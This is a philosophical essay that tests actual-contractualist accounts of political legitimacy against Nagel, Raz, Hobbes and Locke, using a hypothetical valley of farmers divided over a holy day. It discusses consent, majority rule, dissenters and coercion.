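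To block this reply, Nagel needs a reason to keep the truth of Catholicism out of the argument. He proposes "epistemological restraint", which sets a higher standard for using a belief to justify political power than for holding it. A believer can be certain that her religion is true and still recognise that, seen from outside, her believing it is different from its being true. If she can't show others how to tell the two apart without assuming her own religion, her appeal to the truth amounts to an appeal to what she believes. And hardly anyone would grant others a general right to use their own beliefs as grounds for coercion.

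A belief passes the higher standard if its holder can give others her grounds for it, so that they can judge from the same basis as she does. She must also expect that, if they are wrong, something other than their failure to see the truth explains their mistake, such as overlooked evidence or bad reasoning. Nagel thinks that faith and revelation fail this standard, because telling someone about a revelation does not give her the revelation. The believer may still be perfectly justified in her private conviction, so this isn't scepticism.

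Even if the argument succeeds, it falls well short of the individualistic ideal. Nagel thinks it would be impossibly restrictive to allow political power only on premises that nobody could reasonably reject, and more restrictive still to require premises that everyone actually accepts. People reasonably disagree about defence and health care, and he allows the majority to decide. In the valley, epistemological restraint would stop the eighty from relying on a revelation about the holy day. But suppose they argued that farmhands fall ill without a common day of rest, and the twenty weighed the same evidence differently. Restraint would not then stop the eighty from imposing the rule on the twenty, because it excludes only one kind of argument for the rule.

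### Raz's reply and Nagel's change of mind

In *Value Engaged*, Feltham reports Joseph Raz's criticism that there is no gap between good private grounds and good public ones. Suppose a man suddenly feels that there is water under the ground where he is standing. Raz says the man should have no confidence in the feeling until tests have shown that he can find water this way. Once they have, everyone else should be confident in it too. So if a ground is good enough for the man, it is also available to others, and there are no well-founded private beliefs for restraint to exclude.

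Nagel might answer that anyone can check a water diviner's claim by digging, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check a claim about salvation. Perhaps a believer can reasonably trust an experience that others cannot test. Raz would presumably say that if others cannot test it, she shouldn't trust it either. If he is right, her religious belief was never justified, and the reason for keeping it out of politics is the scepticism that Nagel wanted to avoid. The reply to Raz therefore needs an account of how untestable experiences can justify belief, which Nagel's distinction doesn't supply.

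Feltham adds an objection I find more damaging. If some private beliefs are well founded after all, epistemological restraint would identify which convictions the believer should set aside, but it would not explain why she should do so when she has sound reasons for them. It would also allow a false belief that everybody happens to share.

Feltham reports that Nagel repudiated epistemological restraint four years later. In *Equality and Partiality*, Nagel (1991) rests the argument on what he calls Kantian respect. On this view, people treat someone merely as a means if they force her to serve an end that they cannot give her adequate reason to share, even if the end is her own good as they see it. The 1987 article already used this idea to help explain why coercion needs a special justification, but in the book Nagel has to rely on it without the theory of public and private grounds.

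The new argument gives the devout farmer a moral reason to hold back without requiring her to doubt anything. But Feltham argues that it rests on confusing respect for a person with respect for her beliefs. He says that for Kant, respect means protecting people's ability to form and pursue ends, which is compatible with acting on reasons they reject. Suppose the state takes a small tax from someone who opposes all redistribution, and uses the money to save someone else's life. The taxpayer can still run her own life, even though she doesn't accept the reason for the tax.

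Feltham has his own explanation of why mistaken convictions should matter. People see their lives through their beliefs about value, and it is good for them to be able to endorse the course their lives are taking, whether or not those beliefs are true. If a woman rests on the holy day only because the eighty have locked up her plough, how she spends the day makes no sense to her. The eighty have a reason to care about this even if they are right about the holy day.

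This seems to me the most convincing reply to the devout farmer, since it appeals to something she can recognise as a loss to her neighbour. But it is weaker than the individualistic ideal, because Feltham treats the ability to endorse one's own life as one value among several, which other reasons may sometimes outweigh. An actual contractualist wants a person's refusal to be decisive about whether a norm binds her, and still needs the argument from natural freedom to support that.

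### Can the ideal apply to itself?

The devout farmer also complains that the individualistic ideal is itself a moral conception, one she rejects. If liberals stop her from imposing the holy day, they seem to be imposing their own values just as she would have imposed hers. Curco (2015) makes a similar objection to political liberals who want citizens to abstain from claiming truth for their own moral precepts in public. He argues that their strategy fails because this thesis of abstinence cannot be applied to itself.

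Let *I* be the ideal. If *I* binds only those who accept it, it does not bind the farmer, who does not accept it, and she violates no duty under it by imposing the holy day. If it binds her anyway, at least one norm binds someone who doesn't accept it, so *I* is false as a claim about all norms. Neither possibility makes *I* self-contradictory, but the first leaves the twenty with little protection from people who don't accept *I*.

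The most promising answer is that *I* is not a norm of the kind it covers. It states a condition for norms to bind people, and doesn't itself direct anyone to do anything. The principle that a promise binds only if made voluntarily is not itself a promise, and it can be true without anyone promising to respect it. Likewise, if *I* is true, the farmer's command to rest gives her neighbour no duty, whatever the farmer thinks of *I*. In *The Truth in Political Liberalism*, David Estlund distinguishes truths about what people should do that are up to them from truths that are not. A defender of *I* could put it among the truths that are not up to anyone.

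This answer explains why the neighbour need not obey, but not why the farmer has a duty not to lock up the plough. If the ideal covers all norms, she can escape that duty by rejecting it. So I think a defender should limit the ideal to authority and let some requirements, such as not attacking people, bind everyone. The neighbours could then defend their ploughs by force without claiming authority over the farmer. But the farmer will say that the requirement to keep the holy day also binds everyone. The defender then has to argue that she is wrong, and can no longer claim to be neutral between her conception and others.

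Nagel accepts that some people reject liberal impartiality, which he says is no surprise because it is a substantive moral position. In his view it passes its own test because people can defend and attack it with public arguments. He also thinks that liberals don't have to be impartial between liberalism and its rivals, since that would start a meaningless regress of ever higher standpoints. These replies work for Nagel because his standard is public justifiability, but an actual contractualist cannot use them to show that *I* satisfies a test of actual acceptance.

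Modal contractualists could instead count only reasonable people, and define a reasonable person as someone who already accepts their liberal conclusions. Shadd objects that this begs the question. If "reasonable" means only being willing to cooperate fairly and recognising that reasonable people hold different views, a follower of Bakunin can qualify. She values freedom and equality but thinks a centralised state threatens both, so she rejects even a state that only protects people from violence. If coercion is legitimate only when every reasonable person accepts the reasons for it, her refusal makes every law illegitimate.

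Estlund discusses a similar danger of anarchism for Waldron, who requires justification to each person while stressing how widely reasonable people disagree. Estlund suggests that to avoid anarchism, Waldron would have to say that authority can be justifiable to someone who has a reasonable objection to it. An actual contractualist cannot say this, because if the anarchist actually refuses, the state has no authority over her, whether or not her objection is reasonable. Simmons is willing to accept such results, but anyone who finds them absurd has a reason to doubt the ideal.

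### When holding back leaves victims

Suppose one of the sixteen beats his farmhands and sincerely rejects every norm against it. If the ideal covers all norms, no such norm binds him, and he does no wrong. The farmhands could fairly ask why his acceptance matters more than their injuries.

A defender can reply that the farmhands have not accepted the beatings either, and that the man who beats them imposes far more on them than anyone who stops him would impose on him. This is a good reason to let others stop him, but it doesn't show that he had a duty not to beat them, so the ideal about all norms is still wrong about his conduct. The ideal about authority does better, because its defender can say that the man violated a duty that nobody had to create. Nagel considers coercion to prevent such harms clearly justified, since people generally agree that it is bad to be injured, robbed or killed.

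But people also disagree about who counts as a victim. Nagel would apply liberal restraint to abortion and to killing animals for food, because he thinks arguments about them end in a confrontation between personal moral convictions. He concedes that enforcing no view on these matters has the same effect as a law that assumes whatever people choose is permissible. He still thinks the justification matters, because someone who believes abortion is wrong can accept a reason for restraint without accepting that abortion is permissible. That reason may make the law easier for her to live with, but it doesn't protect those she considers the law's victims.

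Nagel does not extend this restraint to the death penalty or nuclear weapons, because the state has to decide about them and cannot leave them to each citizen's conscience. The same is true of the valley's sluice gate. He treats abortion differently because he regards it as a matter of individual conduct. But someone who believes that a foetus has the same claim to life as an adult will deny that abortion is a private matter to be left to one person's conscience. Nagel calls parents' control over their children's lives a problematic intermediate case. A Christian Scientist may refuse medical treatment for himself, but his child has not accepted his religion.

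The valley's oxen cannot accept or reject norms, and the holy day is not meant to bind them, so they belong to neither *A* nor *B*. Yet they may suffer more than anyone if the twenty keep ploughing. If their owners have a duty to let them rest, it cannot depend on the oxen's acceptance, and it would protect them poorly if it depended on the owners' acceptance.

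## Hobbes on those who vote against the sovereign

Thomas Hobbes agreed that nobody has natural authority over anybody else, and he thought a person's political obligations had to come from her own acts. But he concluded that subjects must obey a ruler with unlimited power, and that people who refuse to become subjects have almost no protection from those who do. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, soon after a civil war in which, as he saw it, the English had fought first over politics and then over religious liberty. In her dissertation, *Interpreting Hobbes's "Leviathan"* (1987), Sharon Lloyd takes his question to be how a society can stay at peace when its members disagree deeply about morality and religion and will not tolerate conduct that offends their values.

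Hobbes begins with a state of nature, in which people share no political authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, each person may do whatever she sincerely judges necessary to preserve herself. Since almost anything might be necessary, this is in practice a right to everything. Hobbes thinks the result is war, because people disagree about what they need and what others owe them, and nobody has the standing to settle these disagreements. They can escape it by setting up a sovereign, a person or assembly with the final say.

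Suppose the valley has no government. After a year of raids and burnt barns, the households call a meeting to choose a council that will have the final say in every dispute. Of the sixteen households that firmly reject the holy day, ten attend and vote against the council, because they expect observant farmers to run it. The other six stay on their farms. The remaining 84 households vote in favour.

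### A unanimous covenant and a majority vote

In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes the founding of a commonwealth as a unanimous covenant, made by everyone with everyone else, to authorise whichever ruler the majority chooses. To authorise a ruler is to treat the ruler's actions and judgments as one's own. Those who voted against the ruler must do this too, because they covenanted to accept whatever result the vote produced.

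The sovereign is not a party to this covenant. Hobbes argues that the sovereign could not contract with the people as a whole, because they are not yet a single body, and that separate contracts with each of them would leave nobody to judge whether the sovereign had broken one. The ten households therefore cannot say that the council has forfeited its power by breaking the covenant.

For Hobbes, each household covenants with each of the others, so if 99 households dismissed the council against the wishes of one, they would break their covenant with that one. A single refusal therefore keeps a system in place, rather than blocking it as under the universal form of the test. Even if every household in the valley agreed, they could not lawfully dismiss the council without its permission, since in Hobbes's view they have given it the sovereignty and would be taking back what now belongs to it.

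### Those who came and those who stayed away

Hobbes has two arguments about a person who dissents, and they lead to very different results.

One of Hobbes's arguments is that anyone who voluntarily joined the assembly showed by doing so that he was willing to accept the majority's decision, and so tacitly covenanted to accept it. If he then refuses to accept it or protests against it, he breaks his covenant and acts unjustly. Locke later made a similar argument about majorities. Jonathan Bennett's modernised *Leviathan* (2007), which sometimes follows Hobbes's Latin version, includes a further reason. Unless the losing votes are counted with the majority's, the people have met in vain, because they wanted peace and still have no common ruler.

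This is fairly persuasive about a household that came because it wanted a say in who would rule. It knew that somebody would lose the vote and would have expected the others to accept defeat. But suppose one of the ten came only to say that the meeting had no business choosing a council. Hobbes would take that household's attendance as consent to what it came to refuse. The point about meeting in vain does not help, because it shows only that the assembly needs the losers' agreement. On Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, Hobbes would also have to show that the household knew what others would take its attendance to mean.

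Hobbes has a different argument for the six households that stayed at home. Whether or not a man joined the assembly or was asked for his consent, he must submit to its decrees or remain in the condition of war he was in before, where anyone may destroy him "without injustice".

This second argument makes the council free to use force, but it gives the six no duty to obey. In chapter 18, Hobbes treats injustice as breaking a covenant or taking what one has given away by covenant. The council and the six have no covenant with each other, so neither can treat the other unjustly. The six may hide their ploughs, break into the barn to recover any the council has locked up, or leave the valley at night.

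Hobbes says that "any man whatsoever" may destroy the holdout, so the council has no right over the six that anyone else lacks. The ten, however, are its subjects. Hobbes says that a subject who tries to depose the sovereign is the author of any punishment he suffers for it, because he authorised everything the sovereign does. The six have authorised nothing, so what the council does to them is an act of war.

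"Without injustice" is also narrower than it sounds. Hobbes says that sovereigns cannot treat their subjects unjustly but can commit iniquity, which means violating the laws of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these laws forbid cruelty and direct people to seek peace when they safely can. The right of nature also covers only what a person sincerely thinks she needs to preserve herself. If the six ask only to be left alone and nobody thinks them dangerous, killing them would go beyond that right. But this gives them little protection, because the people with the weapons decide who is dangerous.

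For Hobbes, people outside a commonwealth's authority are also outside its peace, and he gives them no right to be left alone.

### Submitting under threat

The council's men now visit the six farms and tell each household to submit or die. If a household promises to obey, Hobbes thinks the promise binds it. He explains why in chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, on "sovereignty by acquisition", the kind a conqueror gains by force. People who choose a sovereign at a meeting do so out of fear of one another, and people who submit to a conqueror do so out of fear of him. Hobbes therefore argues that if fear made covenants void, nobody in any commonwealth would be obliged to obey.

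This shows at most that some fear is compatible with a binding promise. A farmer who hires a guard because he is afraid of wolves acts from fear, and so does a farmer who pays the guard not to let wolves into his field. In the second case the guard created the danger he charges to remove, which is the usual reason for thinking the farmer owes him nothing. Hobbes would reply that in a state of nature the guard did nothing unjust by making the threat. But a person may be free to make a threat and still be unable to create a duty by making it.

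Even so, Hobbes insists that a conqueror's right to rule comes from the defeated person's own covenant, not from victory alone. A captive in chains has made no such covenant, so he has no obligation and may justly break out and kill his master or carry him off. He becomes obligated only when he promises obedience in return for his life and his master trusts him with the freedom of his body. By the same reasoning, the council could lock the six in a barn for years without gaining any authority over them.

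Hobbes is less strict about requiring actual consent in the case of children. He bases a parent's dominion on the child's consent, "either express, or by other sufficient arguments declared", and says we must suppose that everyone promises obedience to whoever has the power to save or destroy him. Since an infant has made no such promise, Hobbes seems to attribute consent to her because it would be reasonable for her to give it, which is closer to modal contractualism.

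Hobbes's views on war and fear are most troubling in combination. He requires actual acceptance, but the majority may use the threat of force to extract it from those who stayed away, and a promise made under that threat binds them. If all six submit, the set of households that accept the council (*A*) grows from 94 to 100, and the council passes even the universal form of the test. On Simmons's account, promises made under such a threat would not count as consent.

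### Accepting a judge

The ten households that lost the vote still see nothing wrong with haymaking on the holy day, and the covenant does not require them to change their minds. They have accepted a judge to settle disputes, including disputes about what is right, without accepting a moral conception.

Hobbes's sovereign decides who owns what and which actions count as good or evil in law. It also judges which opinions and doctrines help or endanger peace, and decides who may speak to crowds and who examines books before publication. Hobbes reasons that people act on their opinions, so governing their actions well requires governing their opinions well.

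Hobbes holds that a doctrine contrary to peace cannot be true, any more than peace can be against the law of nature. This is his answer to the objection that a true doctrine can cause unrest and that the sovereign would then suppress it. He grants that people may find the truth offensive where false beliefs have become common, but he thinks that a new truth never breaks a real peace. If people are ready to take up arms over an opinion, they are already at war, and the new truth only triggers the fighting. This answer relies on a demanding idea of peace, since by ordinary standards a society can be at peace until someone states an unwelcome truth.

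Hobbes limits how far subjects must obey inwardly. In a passage from chapter 42, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that when a subject obeys a law outwardly without approving of it inwardly, the action is the sovereign's and not hers. A believer can therefore carry out a command she thinks sinful without fearing that God will punish her for it. This seems hard to reconcile with the claim that subjects authorise everything the sovereign does, since authorising an action normally makes a person answerable for it. One solution is that authorising an action, in Hobbes's sense, does not make a person responsible for it. The ten could then not complain about what the council does, but they would not be guilty of it either.

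In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Decriminalising Hobbes*, Lloyd adds that for Hobbes threats cannot change a belief once someone has formed it. But the sovereign can shape what people come to believe, and Hobbes recommends teaching *Leviathan* in the universities. A council could leave the ten to their private opinions and still make sure their children grew up observant. Simmons's objection to a state that creates its own legitimacy by indoctrination applies here.

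### What a subject may still refuse

Chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, contains the best evidence that Hobbes was an actual contractualist. He says there is "no obligation on any man, which ariseth not from some act of his own", because all people are equally free by nature. A subject's obligations therefore depend on what she agreed to, either in words or as implied by her purpose in submitting, which was peace and defence.

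Hobbes concludes that some commands do not bind even those who covenanted. A subject may refuse to kill or wound himself, to let attackers harm him, or to go without food, medicine or anything else he needs to live. He may refuse to confess to a crime unless he is assured of a pardon. A man ordered to fight may send a capable soldier in his place. Rebels facing execution may defend one another, even though their rebellion was unjust, until the sovereign offers them a pardon.

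The sovereign may still kill a subject for exercising some of these liberties. Hobbes distinguishes between saying "kill me, if you please" and "I will kill myself". The first only gives permission, like a patient's consent to surgery. So even with people who have accepted the sovereign, its right to use force goes further than their duty to obey, as it does with those who stayed away. But subjects, unlike those who stayed away, usually have a duty to obey.

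Subjects are also free wherever no law forbids or requires an action. Hobbes's examples include buying and selling, choosing where to live and what to eat, and bringing up children as one thinks best. But the sovereign can remove these liberties by making a law. A more secure liberty is that subjects no longer have to obey once the sovereign can't protect them. Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall called *Leviathan* a rebel's catechism. If each subject may judge whether her protection is adequate, subjects seem to keep much of the private judgment that Hobbes thought caused war.

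### Why the losers might go along

Hobbes hopes that even those who lose the vote will have reasons of their own to accept the result. Nagel calls this a convergence theory of legitimacy, which starts from each person's separate motives and tries to show that they all support the same institutions. For Hobbes, the motive is each person's concern for her own survival. This approach might fail, since one person's safety might require what endangers another's.

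Nagel contrasts this with a common-standpoint theory, in which everyone starts from the same impartial aim. Modern utilitarians, for example, ask everyone to judge institutions by a shared desire for the happiness of all, so people who agree about the facts will also agree about the institutions. Convergence theorists think an arrangement is right because everyone can accept it, whereas utilitarians think its rightness explains why everyone can accept it. But by "acceptable" Nagel means rationally acceptable, and he separates justifying something to a person from persuading her. A household that stubbornly refuses the council despite having every reason to accept it would therefore not prevent convergence. On this reading Hobbes looks more like a modal contractualist.

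Jean Hampton used game theory to work out the convergence in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). Zenzinger explains in a critical notice of the book that Hampton compares choosing a sovereign to a game in which people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Suppose Ada and Ben each want to rule. The table ranks the outcomes from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), with Ada's ranking first.

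| | Ben backs Ada | Ben backs himself |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada backs herself** | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Ada backs Ben** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

Each of them prefers the other's rule to having no single ruler. Hampton suggests that people could solve the problem by voting repeatedly, at first for themselves and then for whoever seemed likely to win. The ten households are like the player who gets her second choice. They wanted a different council, but if they prefer this one to another year of burnt barns, they have a reason to go along with it.

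Zenzinger objects that this requires foresight. Hampton attributes the war in the state of nature partly to short-sighted people, who ignore the future benefits of cooperation. These people would have no reason to change their votes, so only prudent people could set up the sovereign, and the short-sighted would submit to it afterwards out of fear. Many of Hobbes's subjects would then be closer to a conquered people than to voters who lost.

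### Dissenters who fear something worse than death

The table also leaves out religious dissenters like those Hobbes had seen in the civil war. If Ada believes she would lose eternal life by obeying Ben, she would rank his rule below having no ruler. Neither losing the vote nor a threat to kill her would then give her a reason to accept him.

Lloyd's interpretation starts from people with what she calls "transcendent interests", which are concerns that a person will sacrifice her life to pursue, such as salvation, justice, honour or the safety of her children. She rejects the standard reading of Hobbes, which holds that people care most about survival, so a government can keep order by threatening to kill them. Lloyd points out that Hobbes himself saw the problem with this when he asked what would force the army to obey if an army were used to force everyone else.

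On Lloyd's reading, Hobbes tries to give each person a reason to obey the sovereign that they can regard as sufficient given what they already believe. A Christian who cares most about salvation gets an argument from the Bible that salvation requires obedience, and a parent who cares most about raising children safely gets an argument about security. They need not agree about religion as long as each has reason to defer to the same judge. John Rawls, who taught Lloyd, wondered aloud whether Hobbes, rather than he himself, had been the first political liberal.

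This makes acceptance more substantial than it is in chapter 18. There Hobbes dismisses those who claim to have made a covenant with God against their sovereign, and says that even they know it is a lie. Lloyd's Hobbes has to argue with them from their own religious premises. But these arguments may fail. Lloyd says that one cannot know in advance whether Muslims' sacred text supports political obedience as Hobbes thinks the Bible does. And a Christian may read Hobbes's account of Scripture carefully and still think him wrong. If she then refuses to submit, Lloyd's reading explains why force is unlikely to change her mind, but it does not give her an obligation she never took on.

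### An actual contract or a hypothetical one

Interpreters disagree about whether Hobbes needs anyone to have made the covenant. Lewis (1989) describes several positions in *On Using the Concept of Hypothetical Consent*. Alan Zaitchik reads the consent as hypothetical, and notes that Hobbes did not care whether people had ever lived in a state of nature. Rex Martin reads it as actual consent that subjects give continually. They keep their natural right, in his view, but choose not to exercise it on certain conditions. Lewis thinks this would rule out any obligation to obey. The sovereign would have to keep giving real people reasons to go on waiving their rights.

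In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), Gregory Kavka asks what rational people would agree to if they had no state, so his contract is hypothetical. Kraus, in *Contemporary Hobbesian Contractarianism*, also treats Hobbes's contract as a hypothetical choice problem. Kavka used to tell Lloyd that her interpretation of Hobbes was probably the historically correct one and that his own was more interesting. Hampton's games also model a hypothetical choice, but she finds a fallback theory in Hobbes, in which subjects employ the sovereign as their agent and give it only limited power. This theory is more promising for an actual contractualist, because real people can keep or withdraw their support for an agent.

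David Gauthier gives the clearest support for reading Hobbes's contract as actual. In *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), he makes authorisation central to Hobbes's theory. Subjects give the sovereign the use of their rights, so that it acts in their name. Lewis also cites a later article in which Gauthier denies that Hobbes appeals to a hypothetical contract. If the sovereign can act in a subject's name because she authorised it, then it matters a great deal whether she actually did, since, as with Waldron's accident victim, she is not bound by what she would have agreed to.

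Hobbes's text supports Gauthier on this point. If hypothetical agreement were enough to create an obligation, the captive in chains would already have one, since he would surely have agreed to obey in return for his life. Hobbes says the captive has none until he covenants. So Hobbes is an actual contractualist about political obligation, in the relational form, although he is far too ready to find consent in attendance, infancy and surrender. But he allows force against people who have accepted nothing, so he is not an actual contractualist about force. He also doesn't make all of morality depend on acceptance, since the laws of nature direct everyone to seek peace.

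### The holy day under the council

If the eighty voted for the holy day at an ordinary meeting, Hobbes would give them no authority over the others, because nobody would have covenanted to accept the result. They need the council, which may order everyone to rest on the holy day because quarrels about ploughing threaten the peace. The 94 households that attended the vote on the council then have a duty to rest, including the ten that voted against it. The six that did not attend have no such duty, though the council may take their ploughs if it thinks its safety requires this.

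The council may also decide that the holy day is causing the trouble and forbid it. The observant households would then have to work, or at least stop resting together, and Hobbes would not let them refuse by claiming a prior covenant with God. They could still believe the work was wrong. But by accepting a judge, they accepted the risk that it would rule against their moral conception, just as everyone else did.

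Suppose the council does order rest, and it rains for most of the summer. One of the ten households will starve in the winter unless it brings in its hay on the holy day. Hobbes lets subjects disobey when obeying would deprive them of what they need to live, so this household may work, though the council may still punish it.

Whether the eighty may blame those who plough is a separate question. On Lloyd's account of Hobbes's moral theory, a person does wrong when she does something she would fault others for doing. The Coles would therefore do wrong by ploughing, since they believe that everyone ought to rest, but the six would not, since they fault nobody for it. The same principle of reciprocity can, however, count against the six for staying outside the council. If one of them demands that the council punish a neighbour who stole its hay, it expects the neighbour to submit to a judge whom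 it refuses to obey. Lloyd's Hobbes thinks that everyone must make such demands for her own safety, so natural law requires the six to submit too. They would then have a reason to join the covenant, but the council has no authority over them until they do.

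## Locke on those who do not join

Hobbes thinks the six households that stayed at home remain in a condition of war with the council. Locke agrees that they never became its subjects, but he thinks they keep every right they had before the meeting. In section 95 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he argues that any number of people may form a political community without anyone else's permission, because this does not injure the freedom of the rest. Those who stay out "are left as they were in the liberty of the state of nature".

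The founders don't need the six to agree, because the commonwealth takes nothing from the six. But the council may not then give them orders. If it did, they would no longer be as they were, and Locke's reason for letting the others go ahead without them would no longer hold. Locke therefore limits *B*, the people bound, to *A*, the people who accept.

Locke also differs from Hobbes on the ten households that attended and lost the vote. Hobbes took their attendance as agreement to whatever the majority chose, but Locke asks whether each of them agreed to unite with the others in one community. If they did, and then voted against handing power to a council of observant farmers, they are members and must accept the council. If they instead voted against forming any community, they remain outside it with the six.

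Members also bring their land under the community's jurisdiction, but the six never did, so the new commonwealth's territory has six gaps. David Miller, in *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights*, warns that a state formed by consenting landowners may look more like a Swiss cheese than a continuous territory with regular borders.

People who have not joined a government need not be at war with those who have. Locke distinguishes the state of nature, in which people without a common judge may still live together reasonably, from the state of war, which begins when someone uses or threatens force without right. The council and the six can trade and make treaties. Locke thinks a bargain between a Swiss and an American Indian in the woods binds both of them, although they share no government, because people owe it to each other as human beings to keep their word.

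### What members may do to outsiders

Locke holds that natural law forbids everyone to harm others in their life, health, liberty or possessions, and requires them to preserve the rest of mankind when their own survival is not at stake. He argues in chapter 2 of the *Second Treatise* that this law would be useless if nobody could enforce it. Nobody in the state of nature has more authority than anybody else, so if one person may punish offenders, everyone may. Locke calls this right the executive power of the law of nature.

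Locke expects readers to find his doctrine strange, and asks them how a prince can punish a foreigner for a crime. The prince's legislation does not bind the foreigner, who never agreed to it. To an Indian, Locke writes, the lawmakers of England, France and Holland are "men without authority". Yet princes do punish foreign criminals, and hardly anyone objects. Locke concludes that they must be using a right to punish that every human being has.

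The argument is hard to reconcile with chapter 8, where Locke says that anyone travelling on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. If that were true, the prince could punish the foreigner as a temporary subject. But the six live on land that they never put under the council's jurisdiction, and they are not travelling on its roads, so the council could punish them only under the natural right to punish.

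Punishment under that right must be proportionate to the offence and may aim only at restraint and reparation. It should be severe enough to make the crime not worth committing and to deter others from copying it. The injured person has a separate claim to compensation. A magistrate may pardon the offender but can't waive that claim on her behalf.

Suppose one of the six sets fire to a member's barn. Anyone in the valley may stop and punish him, and the owner may make him pay for the barn. If he instead ploughs on the holy day, he damages nobody's life, liberty or possessions, so the members may do nothing to him. The council's other rules do not bind the six either. If the council requires three days' work a year on the sluice, only the members owe it.

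Simmons goes further and separates a state's right to exist, or to rule, from its right to do particular things. He thinks even the government of the Third Reich was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone would have been. It had no legitimacy, and the world would have been better without it. By the same reasoning, the council needs no authority over the six to stop one of them from committing a rape. But this reasoning justifies only what a private person could do in the council's place.

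The six may also punish members who wrong them. Locke admits that people judge badly in their own cases, because self-love makes them partial and anger makes them punish too harshly. He thinks government is the proper remedy, but the council and the six have no government in common. (Robert Nozick later asked whether a protective association may stop such independents from enforcing their own rights by methods it considers unreliable.)

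### Why the majority decides for the members

In sections 96 to 99, Locke argues that the majority may bind everyone who has joined a community. A community is one body and can move only one way at a time, so it must go where "the greater force" carries it. He takes this force to be the consent of the majority. Each member agreed to make the community one body, and so agreed to let the majority move it.

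Locke next considers a member who accepts only the decisions he approves of. His agreement to join would leave him as free as he was before, since anybody in the state of nature may go along with a proposal he likes.

A community might try to avoid binding dissenters by requiring every decision to be unanimous. Locke argues that illness and business will always keep some people away from the assembly, and that those who attend will have different opinions and conflicting interests. He compares joining on these terms to Cato going into the theatre only to walk out again, because the community would break up on the day it began. Rational people, he says, do not found societies in order to dissolve them. He concludes that anyone who joins must be understood to give the majority all the power that the society's purposes require, unless the members expressly agreed on a number larger than a majority.

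Simple arithmetic supports Locke about unanimity. If each of *n* people independently accepts a measure with probability *p*, all of them accept it with probability *p*ⁿ. Even if *p* is 0.99, the chance that everyone accepts is about 0.37 among 100 people and about 0.00004, or one in 23,000, among 1,000. The 100 households of the valley would have that same one-in-23,000 chance of accepting ten such measures without a single refusal. A majority is far more likely. Even if each household accepts with a probability of only 0.6, more than half of the 100 will accept about 97 times in 100.

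The same arithmetic applies to founding the commonwealth. If each household in the valley is 99 per cent likely to join, the chance that all 100 will join is still only 0.37. Locke can require unanimity at this stage because he requires it only of the members, and no particular person has to be a member. Without the rule that those who don't join are left as they were, his theory would be as unworkable as the assembly he ridicules.

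Locke's argument shows that a lasting community needs some way of deciding that one member can't block, but it does not show that a bare majority should decide. The larger party is not always the stronger one, and superior strength would not give it a right to rule anyway. The community could instead use a two-thirds vote, a trusted judge, or even a lottery. Locke's exception for communities that expressly choose a larger number suggests that he regards the simple majority as a default for people who said nothing about the matter when they joined.

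### The members who always lose

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. The ten households lose the vote on the holy day, then on the school, then on who sits on the council. If each household had an independent one-in-five chance of losing each vote, a given household would have about a one-in-ten-million chance of losing ten in a row. These ten households can easily lose that many, because the same religious difference decides every vote.

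Locke could say that the ten consented to this, since they agreed to be outvoted and nobody promised them a share of the victories, so they can't complain about losing. But they could complain if they never had a chance of winning. They may have accepted majority rule because they expected to win some votes and lose others. If the others knew that the ten would always lose, it is doubtful that all of them agreed to the same thing.

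Locke limits what the majority may do. In chapter 9, he argues that nobody can rationally exchange one condition for a worse one, so the legislature's power never extends further than the common good. A law that took the ten's hay and gave it to the other members would exceed that power, however many people voted for it. This limit protects the ten from plunder, but it protects them less from a law that the majority sincerely thinks good for everybody, such as one about what the school should teach.

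Robert Paul Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), objects to majority rule even where the minority loses only once. Wolff thinks people are responsible for deciding for themselves what they ought to do. An autonomous person may do what someone else tells her, but she does it because she judges it right, not because she was told to. A direct democracy that required unanimity for every law would respect this responsibility, since citizens would obey only laws they had willed themselves. Under majority rule, an outvoted citizen has to obey a law she judged wrong. Locke would reply that she promised to obey the majority. Wolff grants that the promise may bind her, but he says she gave up her autonomy in making it, so he does not think majority rule explains how she can stay autonomous under a government.

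Wolff's objection, if applied to all promises, would count against ordinary ones too. Someone who promises to lend a neighbour her horse on Tuesday may wish on Tuesday that she hadn't, but few people think she gave up her autonomy by promising. She knew what she was promising, and her obligation ended after that day. A member of Locke's political society promises to obey laws that nobody has yet thought of, and once he has expressly joined, he normally cannot leave. The objection is much more persuasive against a promise this broad and permanent.

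An actual contractualist could respond by letting people withdraw. Miller imagines a religious minority that joined willingly but has since become alienated from the majority's decisions. He reports that Simmons thinks consent to a state needs periodic reaffirmation. On this view, a group whose consent has lapsed may be allowed to secede if it traps no new dissenters inside the territory it takes. Miller asks who decides that consent has lapsed, and points out that one holdout could block the secession. If nine of the ten neighbouring farms want to leave and the tenth prefers the council, the nine cannot secede unless they persuade or buy out the tenth.

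### Unwilling residents

The six may be making a mistake by staying outside the commonwealth. Locke lists three things the state of nature lacks: a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out the judge's sentences. A decent council provides all three. Simmons reads this as Locke's justification of limited government, and it gives the six good reasons to join. But it doesn't show that they have joined, so the council may be justified and still have no legitimacy towards them. Simmons adds that, for Locke, consent is probably valid only if the government is justified, because valid consent seems to require a government that leaves people no worse off than they would be without one.

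Simmons describes two positions a Lockean might take on what the six owe a good council. On the one he prefers, they have moral reasons not to undermine it, and usually some reason to support it, because everyone should promote justice and other people's happiness. But these are reasons to support every just state, so they don't give any one state a special claim to obedience, just as a duty to help the poor doesn't entitle any particular charity to your money. On the stricter position, the six need only avoid harming others and do their share for those who can't help themselves.

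The six may therefore refuse to take part even if the council cannot survive without them. Simmons thinks that if a state would collapse unless it coerced the unwilling, this counts against its right to coerce them. He makes an exception where other people's well-being depends on an arrangement that can't succeed without a particular person. If the sluice keeps the lower farms from flooding, and maintaining it takes all 100 households, the six may have to help. That duty comes from the danger to the people downstream, so it would not extend to the council's rules on other matters.

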